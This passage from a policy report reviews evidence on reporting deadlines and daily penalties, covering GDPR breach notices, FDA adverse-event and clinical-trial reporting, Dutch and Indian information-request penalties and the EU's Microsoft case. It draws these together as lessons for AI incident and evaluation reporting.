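Before the GDPR took effect, Bisogni and colleagues warned that companies would over-report because regulators did not publish the notices. Dutch organisations, which already had a similar national duty, reported 2,300 breaches in the first quarter of 2017. By comparison, the researchers estimated that 1,264 breaches would have become public across the United States in 2015 if every state had adopted the strictest rules they tested.

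*The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems under GDPR* (2019) reports that EU regulators received 41,502 breach notices in the GDPR's first eight months. The high number alone does not prove that the reports were trivial, because a single letter sent to the wrong address can count as a breach under the GDPR. Better evidence comes from the UK, where the deputy information commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, described the first months in a September 2018 speech. He said the regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third concerned incidents that did not need reporting.

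Fear of fines may explain some of those calls, as in Takáts's model of banks, but companies may also have been unfamiliar with a law that was less than four months old. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need data on whether the share of needless reports fell as companies learned the rules.

Bisogni and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the notices after a grace period, to discourage companies from filing trivial ones. In their American data, states whose attorneys general published the notices had 43% more known breaches, partly because the database they used draws on published notices. Publication would also make reporting more damaging to a company's reputation, which could lead companies with serious breaches not to report them. For AI incidents, that risk seems worse than having to process some trivial notices.

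### Whether notices reduce harm

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared identity theft across states as they adopted breach laws at different times and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. A later analysis with a similar design found no lasting fall in data misuse and no fall in the number of breaches. The estimates could be biased in either direction, because states often pass other consumer protection laws in the same years and people who receive a breach letter may become more likely to report identity theft.

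Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* examines the effects of separate provisions in these laws. According to the abstract reproduced by Public Citizen, requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while laws without an exemption for low-risk breaches increased them by 4%. The first finding supports reporting to an authority as well as to the public, and the second is a further reason to worry about over-reporting. But these studies measure the effect of having a duty to notify, not the effect of how quickly companies fulfil it.

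Washington's attorney general has recommended cutting the state's deadline from 30 days to three, arguing that people who learn of a theft sooner lose less. The benefit would depend heavily on how long breaches take to discover. Hacked companies in Bisogni's sample took about 158 days on average to discover the breach and another 39 to notify people. Cutting the 39 days to three would shorten the total wait by about 18%. Companies discovered the loss or theft of devices and papers after about 18 days, so the same change would shorten that wait by about 63%.

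## Late reports on drugs, devices and clinical trials

Makers of drugs and medical devices in the United States must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that one of their products may have seriously harmed someone. The FDA's records usually show when the company learned of the possible harm and when it reported it, so researchers can measure the delay directly, which they often can't do for data breaches. Most of these reports arrive on time, even though the reporting rules set no daily penalty for late ones. Clinical trial results are late far more often, and the law allows a penalty of more than $10,000 a day for those.

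### Fifteen days for drugs and thirty for devices

A drug company has 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include deaths, hospital stays and birth defects, and a reaction is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it. The 15 days start when the company first receives the information, for example in a call from a doctor. The company doesn't have to establish that the drug caused the reaction before reporting it. If it learns more, it has another 15 days to report that.

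Device manufacturers must report within 30 calendar days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, so the rule covers many near misses that California's AI law leaves out. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm. The 30 days start when any employee becomes aware of the event. Under a similar rule, Twitter's Irish subsidiary would have had less room to argue about whose knowledge counted.

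A company that reports late risks an inspection and a warning letter. For persistent failures, the FDA can go to court or withdraw a drug's approval. It can also seek civil penalties from device manufacturers, up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding before adjustment for inflation. For reporting failures, it can do so only if the violation was significant or knowing, or posed a risk to public health. An ordinary late report therefore probably costs a company nothing directly.

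Hiding a drug reaction can cost a manufacturer far more. According to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, in part because they had not told the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs. The cases also involved unlawful marketing, so the total overstates the penalty for nondisclosure alone.

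### How many reports arrive late

*Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports that the FDA received between 2004 and mid-2014. About 10% of them, or roughly 160,000, missed the 15-day deadline. About 40,000 of the late reports concerned patients who had died. Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports.

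Ma and colleagues suggest that companies may spend longer verifying a death, though the rules give them no extra time for this. Companies may also be slower to report the events that could cost them most in lawsuits and lost sales, as the economic models predict. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also include only the reports that companies eventually sent, and the companies supplied the dates on which they first heard of each event.

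The reporting record for devices is worse. In the *BMJ* study *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart and colleagues (2025) analysed about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them within the 30-day deadline, about 4.5% after 31 to 180 days, and about 9% after more than 180 days. The remaining 15% or so had missing or invalid dates. About 16% of the reports with usable dates were therefore late, and two-thirds of those were more than five months past the deadline.

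Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, and 13 devices accounted for about half. Inspecting those three companies would be a more direct fix than raising penalties for everyone. Because the late reports were so concentrated, an industry average is a poor guide to a typical company. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so one slow company could dominate their average too.

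Slightly more reports were missing dates than were late, and a regulator can't easily show that an undated report is late.

Reporting has shown little sign of improvement since. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, November 2026) described a new study of device reports. The researchers said that the FDA had let some companies send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information, which led to an undercount of at least 12,000 events. If so, the problem is honesty as well as speed, and the FDA's tolerance contributed to both.

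Much of the delay comes before the company's deadline even starts, because a patient or doctor first has to suspect the drug. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the whole time from the start of a reaction to the FDA's receipt of a report. For three drugs with reactions that were not yet known, the FDA issued public advisories, and the median lag then fell sharply:

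| Drug | Before the advisory | After the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin (an antibiotic) | 327.5 days | 16 days |
| Varenicline (for quitting smoking) | 173 days | 57 days |
| Exenatide (for diabetes) | 238 days | 87 days |

The comparison has no control group, and some of the fall may be an artefact, because reactions that began after the advisory had less time to be reported very late. But the size of the fall suggests that people report faster once they know what to look for, as AI developers seem to have done after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. A penalty on the manufacturer could not have had the same effect, because the manufacturer did not yet know about most of these reactions.

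### A daily penalty that nobody has paid

The American law on trial results is the clearest test of a daily penalty that a regulator doesn't enforce. Since 2007, it has required the organisations responsible for many drug and device trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. They have one year from the date the last participant was examined for the trial's main outcome. The law excludes observational studies, phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. Detailed rules didn't take effect until 2017.

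DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due under these rules by September 2019. This count excludes 666 trials with permission to delay and any whose status was unclear. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523. The median time to submission was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline.

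The deadline did influence sponsors, especially companies, whose submissions rose steeply as the one-year limit approached. But once a trial was overdue, its results were more likely to stay missing if its sponsor was a company. One possible explanation is that the deadline prompts organised companies to file routine results, so the results still missing include some that companies would rather not publish. Many of the trials with missing results may also have belonged to companies that had closed.

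The odds of on-time reporting were about 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest, after allowing for other differences. Trials run by the US government had the worst on-time rate, at 31.4%. Frontier AI developers have legal departments and should resemble the experienced sponsors, though even drug companies did poorly overall. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) later found that only 43.2% of 3,951 industry trials had complied fully.

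DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought the FDA over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine. At the maximum rate then in force, $12,103 a day, $4 billion corresponds to about 330,000 days of lateness across all the trials.

However, sponsors did not owe this money, because as of September 2019 the FDA had not sent anyone a formal Notice of Noncompliance. The FDA first sends a warning called a Pre-Notice, then reviews the case and may send the formal Notice. The daily penalty can begin only if the sponsor still hasn't corrected the violation 30 days after that Notice.

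A sponsor could therefore wait for a formal Notice, post its results within 30 days, and pay no daily penalty, however late the results were. Acceleron Pharma, a biotechnology company, did roughly this, whether or not it planned to. According to RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov*, Acceleron's trial ended in June 2017, so its results would normally have been due in June 2018. The company ignored a Pre-Notice in July 2020 and reported within a month of receiving a formal Notice in April 2021. A $10,000 daily penalty running from the original deadline would have reached about $10 million.

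### What happened when the FDA wrote to individual sponsors

Ramachandran and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain every Pre-Notice that the FDA sent from 2013 to April 2021. There were only 58, and 57 of them concerned missing results. By August 2021, more than 90% of the recipients of those 57 had reported the results, typically about three weeks after the letter. The first three sponsors to receive formal Notices all reported within a month.

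| What the sponsor faced | Cases | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty in the statute | 4,209 trials due by September 2019 | 41% on time, 64% at any time |
| A Pre-Notice | 57 | Over 90% reported, with a median of about three weeks |
| A formal Notice | First 3 | All reported within a month |

In these letters, the FDA told a sponsor that it knew which trial lacked results and would check again in 30 days. Sponsors typically responded after three weeks, which suggests that the date mattered. The FDA was vaguer about penalties. In one letter, it wrote that the company "may receive" a formal Notice and that the agency "may thereafter initiate" a case for a civil penalty. It also mentioned possible injunctions and criminal prosecution. UAEM (Universities Allied for Essential Medicines), a campaign group, found that the FDA did not consistently specify when it would take these steps. The letters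 also often came long after the missed deadline.

No sponsor paid a fine in these cases, but the daily penalty may still have mattered. A letter that mentions a fine of more than $10,000 a day probably worries a company more than one that mentions no penalty. The FDA's letters seem to have worked much better than the email reminders described earlier, although they went to different sponsors, whom the FDA didn't choose at random.

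### Did the FDA pick the easy cases?

The response rate would be misleading if the FDA had mostly written to sponsors that were about to report anyway. The agency finds cases through inspections and complaints, and says it gives priority to riskier trials, trials of public health importance, and sponsors with a history of violations. Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, compared 32 cases with these priorities. Only 22% of the Pre-Notices were for trials that closely met them, and one formal Notice concerned a cream for acne rosacea. So the stated priorities don't explain very well which sponsors the FDA warned, and any focus on repeat offenders should have lowered the response rate.

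Most recipients of these letters were companies, and none were federal agencies. Companies post more results on time than other sponsors do, but their overdue trials are more likely to stay unreported. All the recipients appeared to be late already, so choosing companies should also have reduced the response rate.

The speed of the responses is harder to explain by selection. Of the 2,487 trials that missed their deadline in DeVito and colleagues' data, 39% had posted late results. Even if that share of overdue trials reported within any six months, at a steady pace, only about 6% would report in any given three weeks. After a Pre-Notice, roughly 45% reported within three weeks, since 90% or more reported and their median time was about three weeks. It is very unlikely that the FDA happened to choose so many sponsors just before they would have reported anyway.

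The formal Notices offer a further check, because the FDA sends them only to sponsors that have failed to act on a Pre-Notice. Even among these difficult cases, the first three sponsors reported within a month, though three is a very small sample. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* reports that four of the five sponsors with formal Notices by July 2023 had addressed the problem. The fifth Notice dates from 19 July, so that sponsor may just have needed more time.

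The 90% figure may overstate the letters' effect. An inspection or complaint might have prompted a sponsor to start work on its results before the letter came. The FDA may also have avoided writing to sponsors that couldn't answer, since it says it can close a case without further action when the sponsor is a defunct company. The FDA sent letters in 2013–14 and again from 2020, so some of the sponsors counted in the 90% had more than seven years to respond.

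Curtin and colleagues found that sponsors complied sooner when the FDA wrote to them sooner, but this is weaker evidence that the letters work than it seems. The FDA writes only to sponsors that haven't reported yet, so a sponsor that gets its letter two years late must report at least two years late. The correlation would appear even if sponsors ignored the letters.

Selection may well have inflated the 90% figure, but it probably doesn't account for most of the effect. It is less clear which part of the letters worked. Acceleron faced a possible fine, and it also faced publicity because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the registry, noted the violation on the trial's public entry. But early Pre-Notices were private, and most recipients still responded.

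### Enforcement up to 2026

Campaigners saw these results as a reason for the FDA to send many more letters. In 2023 UAEM petitioned it to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and to impose fines, according to the FDA's reply (2024). The FDA refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, but began to publish its Pre-Notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Wicks and Clissold (2026) calculate in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* that it had sent 232 since 2013 by 24 April 2026. That works out to about 35 a year since the earlier count in 2021, more than before but far fewer than UAEM wanted.

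In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal Notices and no penalties for any of them. The maximum daily penalty had risen with inflation to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026). At that rate, a year of penalties would cost a sponsor about $5.5 million per trial.

In March 2026 the FDA announced that it had sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or hadn't completed quality checks (FDA, 2026). Its analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covered. The FDA had identified these trials with an automated search instead of reviewing each one, and it described the messages as an additional chance to comply before it considered further action.

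TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results, welcomed the messages in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026). It had suggested this approach and expected it to get hundreds of missing results published. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had helped collect the earlier letters, worried that the approach might be "more symbolic than substantive", and others wanted the FDA to start fining sponsors.

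The messages could help show how much the individual threat matters. They gave no date for a formal decision, and a sponsor could guess that the FDA had not examined its case closely. If far fewer than 90% respond, that would suggest the earlier letters worked because they were individual and credible, or that the FDA had selected unusually responsive sponsors. TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and check which have posted their results. A comparison with similar trials that didn't receive a message would be more informative.

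In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The Supreme Court's ruling in *SEC v. Jarkesy* may limit the FDA's ability to impose penalties through its own proceedings rather than in court, according to MedPath's *FDA Increases Scrutiny on Clinical Trial Data Reporting*.

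Missing results have become less common even without fines. DeVito and colleagues found that 36% of covered trials had no results in September 2019. Their public tracker showed about 22% in October 2023, and TranspariMED cites an independent estimate of 21.5% for 2026. Some of this improvement is automatic, because older trials have had more time to post late results. The NIH also became more active after a critical audit in 2022. It sent over 300 letters to grantee organisations, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, and can withhold their funding.

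Reporting is still slow. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) looked at 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that the average time to posting exceeded one year. Some of these delays were probably lawful, since sponsors can get extra time for products that the FDA hasn't approved yet.

### Why the penalty stayed on paper

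Enforcement takes more work than the simple one-year deadline suggests. The FDA often has to search a trial's files to establish whether the law covers it, which TranspariMED blames on bad drafting. The gap between the FDA's estimate of 29.6% and the independent estimate of 21.5% shows how much the figure can depend on which trials are counted. Ramachandran and colleagues also point out that Congress gave the FDA and NIH no new money to enforce the law, and a daily penalty is of little use if the regulator can't afford to find out who owes it.

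People also disagree about why sponsors are late. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, think most failures come from overlooked deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is less common in universities, where researchers gain little from publishing an unsuccessful trial. A letter to a named person helps when the cause is confusion or neglect. A company hiding a bad result might need a larger threat, though the letters' high response rate suggests that few recipients were determined to withhold results.

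When sponsors post results, the quality seems good. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the registry's results were often more complete than those in medical journals, though they did not assess quality themselves. The registry requires results in standard tables, and NIH staff check them. A company hurrying to comply after a warning letter could still fill in the tables carelessly, and nobody has tested whether quality drops in such cases.

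### The parallel with AI evaluations

Trial results are the closest equivalent to the AI evaluations that developers may prefer not to publish. In both cases, the company that tests a product also profits from it, and may be tempted to publish good results sooner than bad ones. Like the trial law, the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require publication of some of this work.

However, regulators know much more about missing trial results than about missing AI evaluations. Sponsors have to register a trial and give its completion date, so anyone can see which results are overdue. They must also keep the entry accurate, and a sponsor that appears late because it entered the wrong date has still broken the law. AI developers don't have to register an evaluation before they run it. A state could write to a developer that released a model without the required transparency report, but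 it couldn't demand the results of a test it didn't know about.

Legislators could narrow this gap by making developers register in advance the safety evaluations they rely on when deciding whether to release a model, with a planned end date for each. A regulator could then ask for a specific document by a specific date. Registering every test would be impractical because developers run many small tests and change them often.

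## Daily fines for withheld information: public bodies and companies

The FDA has yet to charge anyone its daily penalty for unreported trial results, but other authorities and courts have made public bodies and companies pay daily penalties. The Netherlands did this on a large scale, but there is little sign that it sped up answers to information requests. Microsoft complied with the European Commission's demands only after several years and more than €1 billion in penalties.

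### Dutch payments for late decisions

From 1 October 2009, a new Dutch law entitled people to money when a public body was late in deciding on their request. It covered permits, benefits and subsidies as well as requests for government information. The applicant had to send a written notice that the decision was overdue. If the body still hadn't decided two weeks later, it owed €20 a day for 14 days, €30 a day for the next 14 and €40 a day for another 14, up to a maximum of €1,260 after 42 days.

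Anyone still waiting could go to court, where the penalties were larger. According to BMC Onderzoek's *Monitor Wet dwangsom*, a study of Dutch municipalities, judges typically set a new deadline and a penalty of €100 a day, up to €15,000. One municipality that had repeatedly missed deadlines faced €350 a day, up to €52,000.

BMC Onderzoek, a research firm, surveyed municipalities in 2010 and 2011 about how often they decided on time.

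| Type of decision | Before the law | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | 56% | 72% |
| Social support services | 45% | 69% |
| Local permits | 53% | 77% |
| Welfare subsidies | 42% | 73% |
| Objections to earlier decisions | 7% | 38% |
| Information requests | 73% | 71% |

The first four rows show the share of municipalities that decided at least 80% of cases on time. The last two rows show the share that decided every case on time. Their "before" figures are for 2009, which includes three months under the new law.

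The large improvement in the first four rows is self-reported, and far fewer municipalities answered these questions in the second survey. Many were already trying to improve their services. When asked whether their departments cared more about deadlines than before, 38% said yes, because of the law, and 37% said yes, for other reasons. Of the municipalities that had changed how they handled applications, 13% had given themselves longer deadlines. The law also lengthened the deadline for objections, which probably explains part of the jump in that row.

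The law also extended the deadline for answering information requests from two weeks to four, yet municipalities did no better. In a later official evaluation, *Evaluatie afschaffing dwangsomregeling Wet openbaarheid van bestuur*, Koeman and Koopmans (2020) take this as a sign that the penalty may not have worked as expected. That may be a little harsh, because a municipality with more requests has more chances to miss a deadline. If each request has a 95% chance of being answered on time, a municipality with seven requests has a 70% chance of answering them all on time, but one with 14 has only a 49% chance. Half of the municipalities said the law had brought them more requests, so there could have been some improvement that the flat figures don't show.

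### What officials thought of the penalty

*Evaluatie van een drietal versnellingsinstrumenten uit de Awb* (Schueler, Blekemolen and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 253 Dutch public bodies, mostly municipalities. Of those that answered the question, 62% did not think the penalty had made decisions faster, while 26% thought it had, though most of these saw only a slight improvement.

Their interviews gave a more favourable picture. Nearly all the public bodies interviewed said the penalty had some effect, mainly because it made lateness visible. Managers brought up penalties in performance reviews, and department heads had to explain them to their directors. The amount mattered less. Companies and citizens thought it was too small to make a public body hurry, and some said a body facing a difficult decision might prefer to pay and "buy time". Officials admitted that they sometimes did so when a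 case was complicated.

The written notice seems to have been useful even when no penalty followed. Some people who sent one got a decision soon afterwards, and about a quarter of the bodies that answered a question about payments had never had to pay after a notice. This resembles the response to the FDA's warning letters. But because a body owed nothing until two weeks after a notice, it had no financial reason to decide before one arrived. Many people never sent one, either because they didn't know about the penalty or because they didn't want to antagonise an authority they depended on.

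The evidence on the quality of decisions is limited to opinions. In *Monitor Wet dwangsom*, 17% of municipalities agreed that the law was putting the quality of their decisions under pressure, and 77% disagreed. Among municipalities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, 35% agreed, but only 17 of those took part. Several respondents to Schueler and colleagues' survey warned that officials might refuse an application just to meet the deadline. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a hurried report that an incident was harmless.

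### Requests made for the money

The penalty gave people a reason to want a late answer. Some sent vague or complicated requests just before the holidays, apparently hoping that the municipality would miss the deadline. Koeman and Koopmans give averages from a survey of more than 200 municipalities, from which one can work out how many requests aroused no suspicion:

| Year | Requests per municipality | Suspected of seeking money | Not suspected |
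|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| 2012 | 18.5 | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| 2013 | 33.5 | 18.3 | 15.2 |

Municipalities had an interest in calling requests abusive. Even in 2008, before the penalty existed, they suspected that about a tenth of requests were abusive, although some of those requesters may have hoped to recover legal costs. But suspected requests rose much faster than others, and the money seems the best explanation. Unsuspected requests also more than doubled, so the law may have encouraged some people who really wanted the information.

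The abuse cost about €8 million to €14 million a year, according to a letter from the interior minister, *Toepassing van de Wet openbaarheid van bestuur* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2020). In a 2014 memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government also argued that officials dealing with abusive requests had less time for honest ones.

Parliament removed information requests from the scheme on 1 October 2016. Koeman and Koopmans found that requests made for money almost disappeared. Utrecht received 178 requests in total in the six months starting in October 2015, and 103 in the same months a year later.

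### Response times after the penalty ended

If the penalty had been making public bodies answer faster, they should have slowed down after October 2016. Koeman and Koopmans tested this with 2,397 decisions by ministries, collected by the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. Ministries made 39% of these decisions within ten weeks in 2016, 38% in 2017, 33% in 2018 and 29% in 2019.

This looks like a gradual decline rather than a response to one change in the law. The data don't cover earlier years, so the decline may have begun while the penalty still applied. Requests were also growing larger and more complex, partly because officials now had to search emails and WhatsApp messages. Koeman and Koopmans concluded that either the larger, more complex requests or the loss of the penalty could explain the slowdown.

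The effect would also be hard to detect at ministries, because officials there recalled no more than a handful of money-seeking requests per department, and the total paid in penalties seems to have been small. Municipalities had more at stake, but Utrecht is the only one for which the evaluation has response times from both periods. Its average rose slightly, from 6.4 to 6.9 weeks, entirely because of November 2016, when the average was 11 weeks. Without the two Novembers, and with each month weighted by its number of requests, the average was 6.1 weeks before the change and 6.0 after.

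Utrecht did not become faster, even though it had 42% fewer requests to answer. The effects of the smaller workload and the weaker incentive may have cancelled out, or the abusive requests may have been quick to deal with. Data from one city over two winters isn't enough to determine the reason.

The government had assured the Tweede Kamer that people could still go to court over a late decision, but few seem to have done so. Published judgments on information requests that contained the phrase "not on time" fell from 135 in the year before the change to 82 in the year to September 2019, though some recent judgments may not have been online yet.

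Ministries kept getting slower for years, then improved without the automatic penalty. Wiemers, Enthoven and colleagues (2026) report in *Een Zwaluw* that the average response time rose from 161 days in 2021 to 188 in 2024, then fell to 143 in 2025. They attribute the improvement to better processes and more attention to the problem. A ministry spends about 102 hours working on a request, so most of the 143 days is waiting time. Earlier, Amsterdam had more than halved its response times by measuring how long each step took. Ministries still exceeded the legal maximum of 42 days in 77% of cases, although this figure doesn't account for lawful suspensions.

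### When an authority pays and stays late

Dutch immigration cases show how large these penalties can become without clearing a backlog. The Ministerie van Asiel en Migratie (2026) confirmed that the immigration service, the IND, paid €36.8 million for late decisions in 2024 and €79 million in 2025. It paid about €99 million in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly €14 million a month, more than twice the monthly average for 2025.

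IND's *Afschaffing bestuurlijke dwangsom* (2025) explains that the automatic penalty had ended for immigration cases in April 2025. Courts could still impose one. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the minister reported the service's view that penalty proceedings don't speed up its work. The service has an obvious interest in saying so, but a minister had also told the Tweede Kamer a year earlier that the service couldn't clear its backlog even if the number of new applications stayed the same. A penalty can't quickly add trained staff, and it may only change whose case the staff decide first.

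A frontier developer can hire investigators more easily than a government agency can hire caseworkers, so a staff shortage is a weaker excuse when the developer reports late.

### India charges the official

India's Right to Information Act of 2005 gives officials 30 days to answer most requests. An official who is late without reasonable cause must personally pay 250 rupees a day, up to 25,000 rupees (less than $300). Unlike the Dutch penalty, India's also applies to officials who knowingly give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or who destroy information someone has requested.

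The commissions that hear appeals rarely use this power. Satark Nagrik Sangathan (2025), a citizens' group that monitors them, found that they imposed no penalty in 98% of the cases where they potentially could have. The number of such cases may be an estimate. According to The Hindu, the group assumed for an earlier report card that 59% of cases involved a violation, based on previous research, which gave 68,900 cases that deserved a penalty in 15 months. Some officials may have had a good excuse, but even if only a tenth of the cases behind the 98% figure deserved a penalty, most of the officials responsible would have escaped one.

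Penalties at the national level are very small. According to Counterview's *From penalty of Re 1 to zero rejections* (2026), the Central Information Commission, which handles appeals against national bodies, imposed penalties of 156,750 rupees in 2024–25, of which officials paid 99,815. At 250 rupees a day, the penalties imposed equal 627 days of delay, in a year when national bodies answered about 1.38 million requests.

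Even these records are unreliable. Counterview's *RTI at 21* (2026) notes that a table in the same annual report shows only 453 rupees collected, including individual penalties of one or two rupees, although the legal minimum is 250.

Appeals are also slow. Satark Nagrik Sangathan estimated that 18 commissions would need more than a year to decide an appeal filed in July 2025. The penalty reaches its cap after 100 days, so it would stop growing well before those commissions decided the appeal.

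None of this shows that personal penalties fail when authorities impose them. In the Indian voter registration experiment described earlier, officials responded to information requests because they feared for their careers. Even a rare penalty may worry an official if it is recorded in a personnel file.

### Washington lets judges set the rate

In Washington State, an agency has five business days to provide a record, refuse it or estimate when it will answer. A requester who proves in court that the agency wrongly withheld a record can receive up to $100 for each day of the delay, plus legal costs. The judge chooses the daily rate, which had to be at least $5 until 2011.

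The best-known case began in May 1997, when Armen Yousoufian asked King County, which includes Seattle, for studies on the financing of sports stadiums. Voters were about to decide in a referendum whether to help pay for a new stadium. The county falsely told Yousoufian that it had produced all the documents and that staff were searching the archives. He received the last records only after he sued in 2000, years after the vote.

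The courts counted 8,252 days of delay, or more than 22 years, because they counted separately for different groups of records. They then argued for years about the rate:

| Daily rate | Penalty for 8,252 days |
|---|---|
| $5 (the legal minimum at the time) | $41,260 |
| $15 (a trial court's second attempt) | $123,780 |
| $45 (the state Supreme Court in 2010) | $371,340 |
| $100 (the legal maximum) | $825,200 |

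While withholding the records, the county could not have known whether a day of delay would cost it $5 or $100 per group of records. That uncertainty weakens the incentive to hurry, especially when the final ruling comes almost 13 years after the request. But a judge who sets the rate can take honesty into account. In its 2010 ruling, the Supreme Court listed dishonesty, poor staff training and an unreasonable explanation as reasons to raise the rate, and good faith and a prompt, helpful response as reasons to lower it.

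A version of this could suit AI incidents if the regulator announced the rates in advance. A developer that was late because it misled the regulator would pay more per day than one that was late because its investigation was difficult.

### Who pays and who collects

The three schemes differ in who loses money from a delay and who gains it.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives the money | Who has to act first |
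|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, information requests, 2009–16 | The public body | The requester | The requester, by sending a notice |
| India | The official | The government | The information commission |
| Washington State | The agency | The requester | The requester, by suing |

When a public body pays, the money comes from taxpayers, and the person causing the delay may not notice. King County had about 1.9 million residents in 2010, so the Yousoufian penalty cost each resident about 19 cents. This fits what Dutch officials said about the importance of visibility and performance reviews. When a company pays, its owners lose profits. But the lawyer or engineer holding up a report may feel little of that loss unless executives treat the penalty as that person's failure.

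Making individuals pay gives them a much stronger reason to act. It can also be unfair, because the official who answers requests may be waiting for a superior or another department, so commissions may hesitate to punish anyone. Satark Nagrik Sangathan's *Report Card on the Performance of Information Commissions in India, 2024-25* (2025) calls them "extremely reluctant" to do so. If AI incident rules imposed personal penalties, an employee who realised that a report was overdue would also have a reason to keep quiet, and the company's eventual disclosure might depend on that employee speaking up.

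Paying the requester gives someone outside government a reason to enforce the deadline, which helps when the regulator lacks the money or will to do so. It also rewards people for causing delays, as the Dutch discovered. Washington State had a similar concern about prisoners, and since 2011 its courts can award them daily penalties only if the agency acted in bad faith. Both the benefit and the abuse would be less likely with AI incident reports, because the people affected by a hidden incident don't know they have anything to claim.

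### Microsoft's technical documentation

The European Commission's case against Microsoft involved far larger sums. In 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by keeping rivals from making server software that worked properly with Windows. It fined the company €497 million and ordered it to disclose the technical information that rivals needed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
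| 24 March 2004 | The Commission gives Microsoft 120 days to disclose complete and accurate information |
| 10 November 2005 | The Commission threatens up to €2 million a day if Microsoft doesn't comply by 15 December |
| 12 July 2006 | The Commission charges €1.5 million a day for 16 December to 20 June, 187 days, or €280.5 million. It threatens up to €3 million a day from 31 July |
| 23 November 2006 | Microsoft submits revised documentation by a new deadline |
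| 17 September 2007 | An EU court upholds the main parts of the 2004 decision |
| 22 October 2007 | The Commission announces that Microsoft now complies, after the company cut what it charged rivals |
| 27 February 2008 | The Commission charges €899 million for unreasonable prices up to 21 October 2007. A court later cuts this to €860 million |

Microsoft had supplied documentation before the daily penalty began, but the parties disputed whether anyone could use it. An independent expert, chosen by the Commission from candidates Microsoft proposed, tested the documents and found them seriously inadequate. Because the order required complete and accurate information, Microsoft couldn't stop the penalty just by sending more pages. This is the best example here of a daily penalty aimed at quality as well as speed, and it depended on someone with the skill to check the documents.

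It is less clear how much the penalty hurried Microsoft. The company knew from November 2005 that each day could cost up to €2 million, yet it failed to comply for at least 187 days. The daily fine it eventually received was about 1.6% of its average daily revenue, which it could easily afford. The revised documentation came less than four months after a higher threatened fine took effect, which suggests the threat helped. But Microsoft said the Commission hadn't made clear what it wanted, and in 2006 the two sides and the expert agreed on a detailed work plan, so clearer instructions could explain some of the progress.

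The 2008 penalty concerned the price Microsoft charged for the information rather than the information's completeness. It averaged €1.84 million a day over 488 days. Microsoft changed its prices five weeks after losing in court, so losing hope of a successful appeal may have influenced it more than the daily penalty.

The Commission's power in the Microsoft case came from EU competition law, which allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The AI Office's new daily penalty for some AI products has the same cap. The case suggests that even penalties on this scale may take months or years to work when a company disputes the demand.

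### 4chan and a penalty of £100 a day

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the anonymous online message board 4chan much less. It had asked the site's operator for a written assessment of the risks from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue, as the UK's Online Safety Act allows, but the operator supplied neither.

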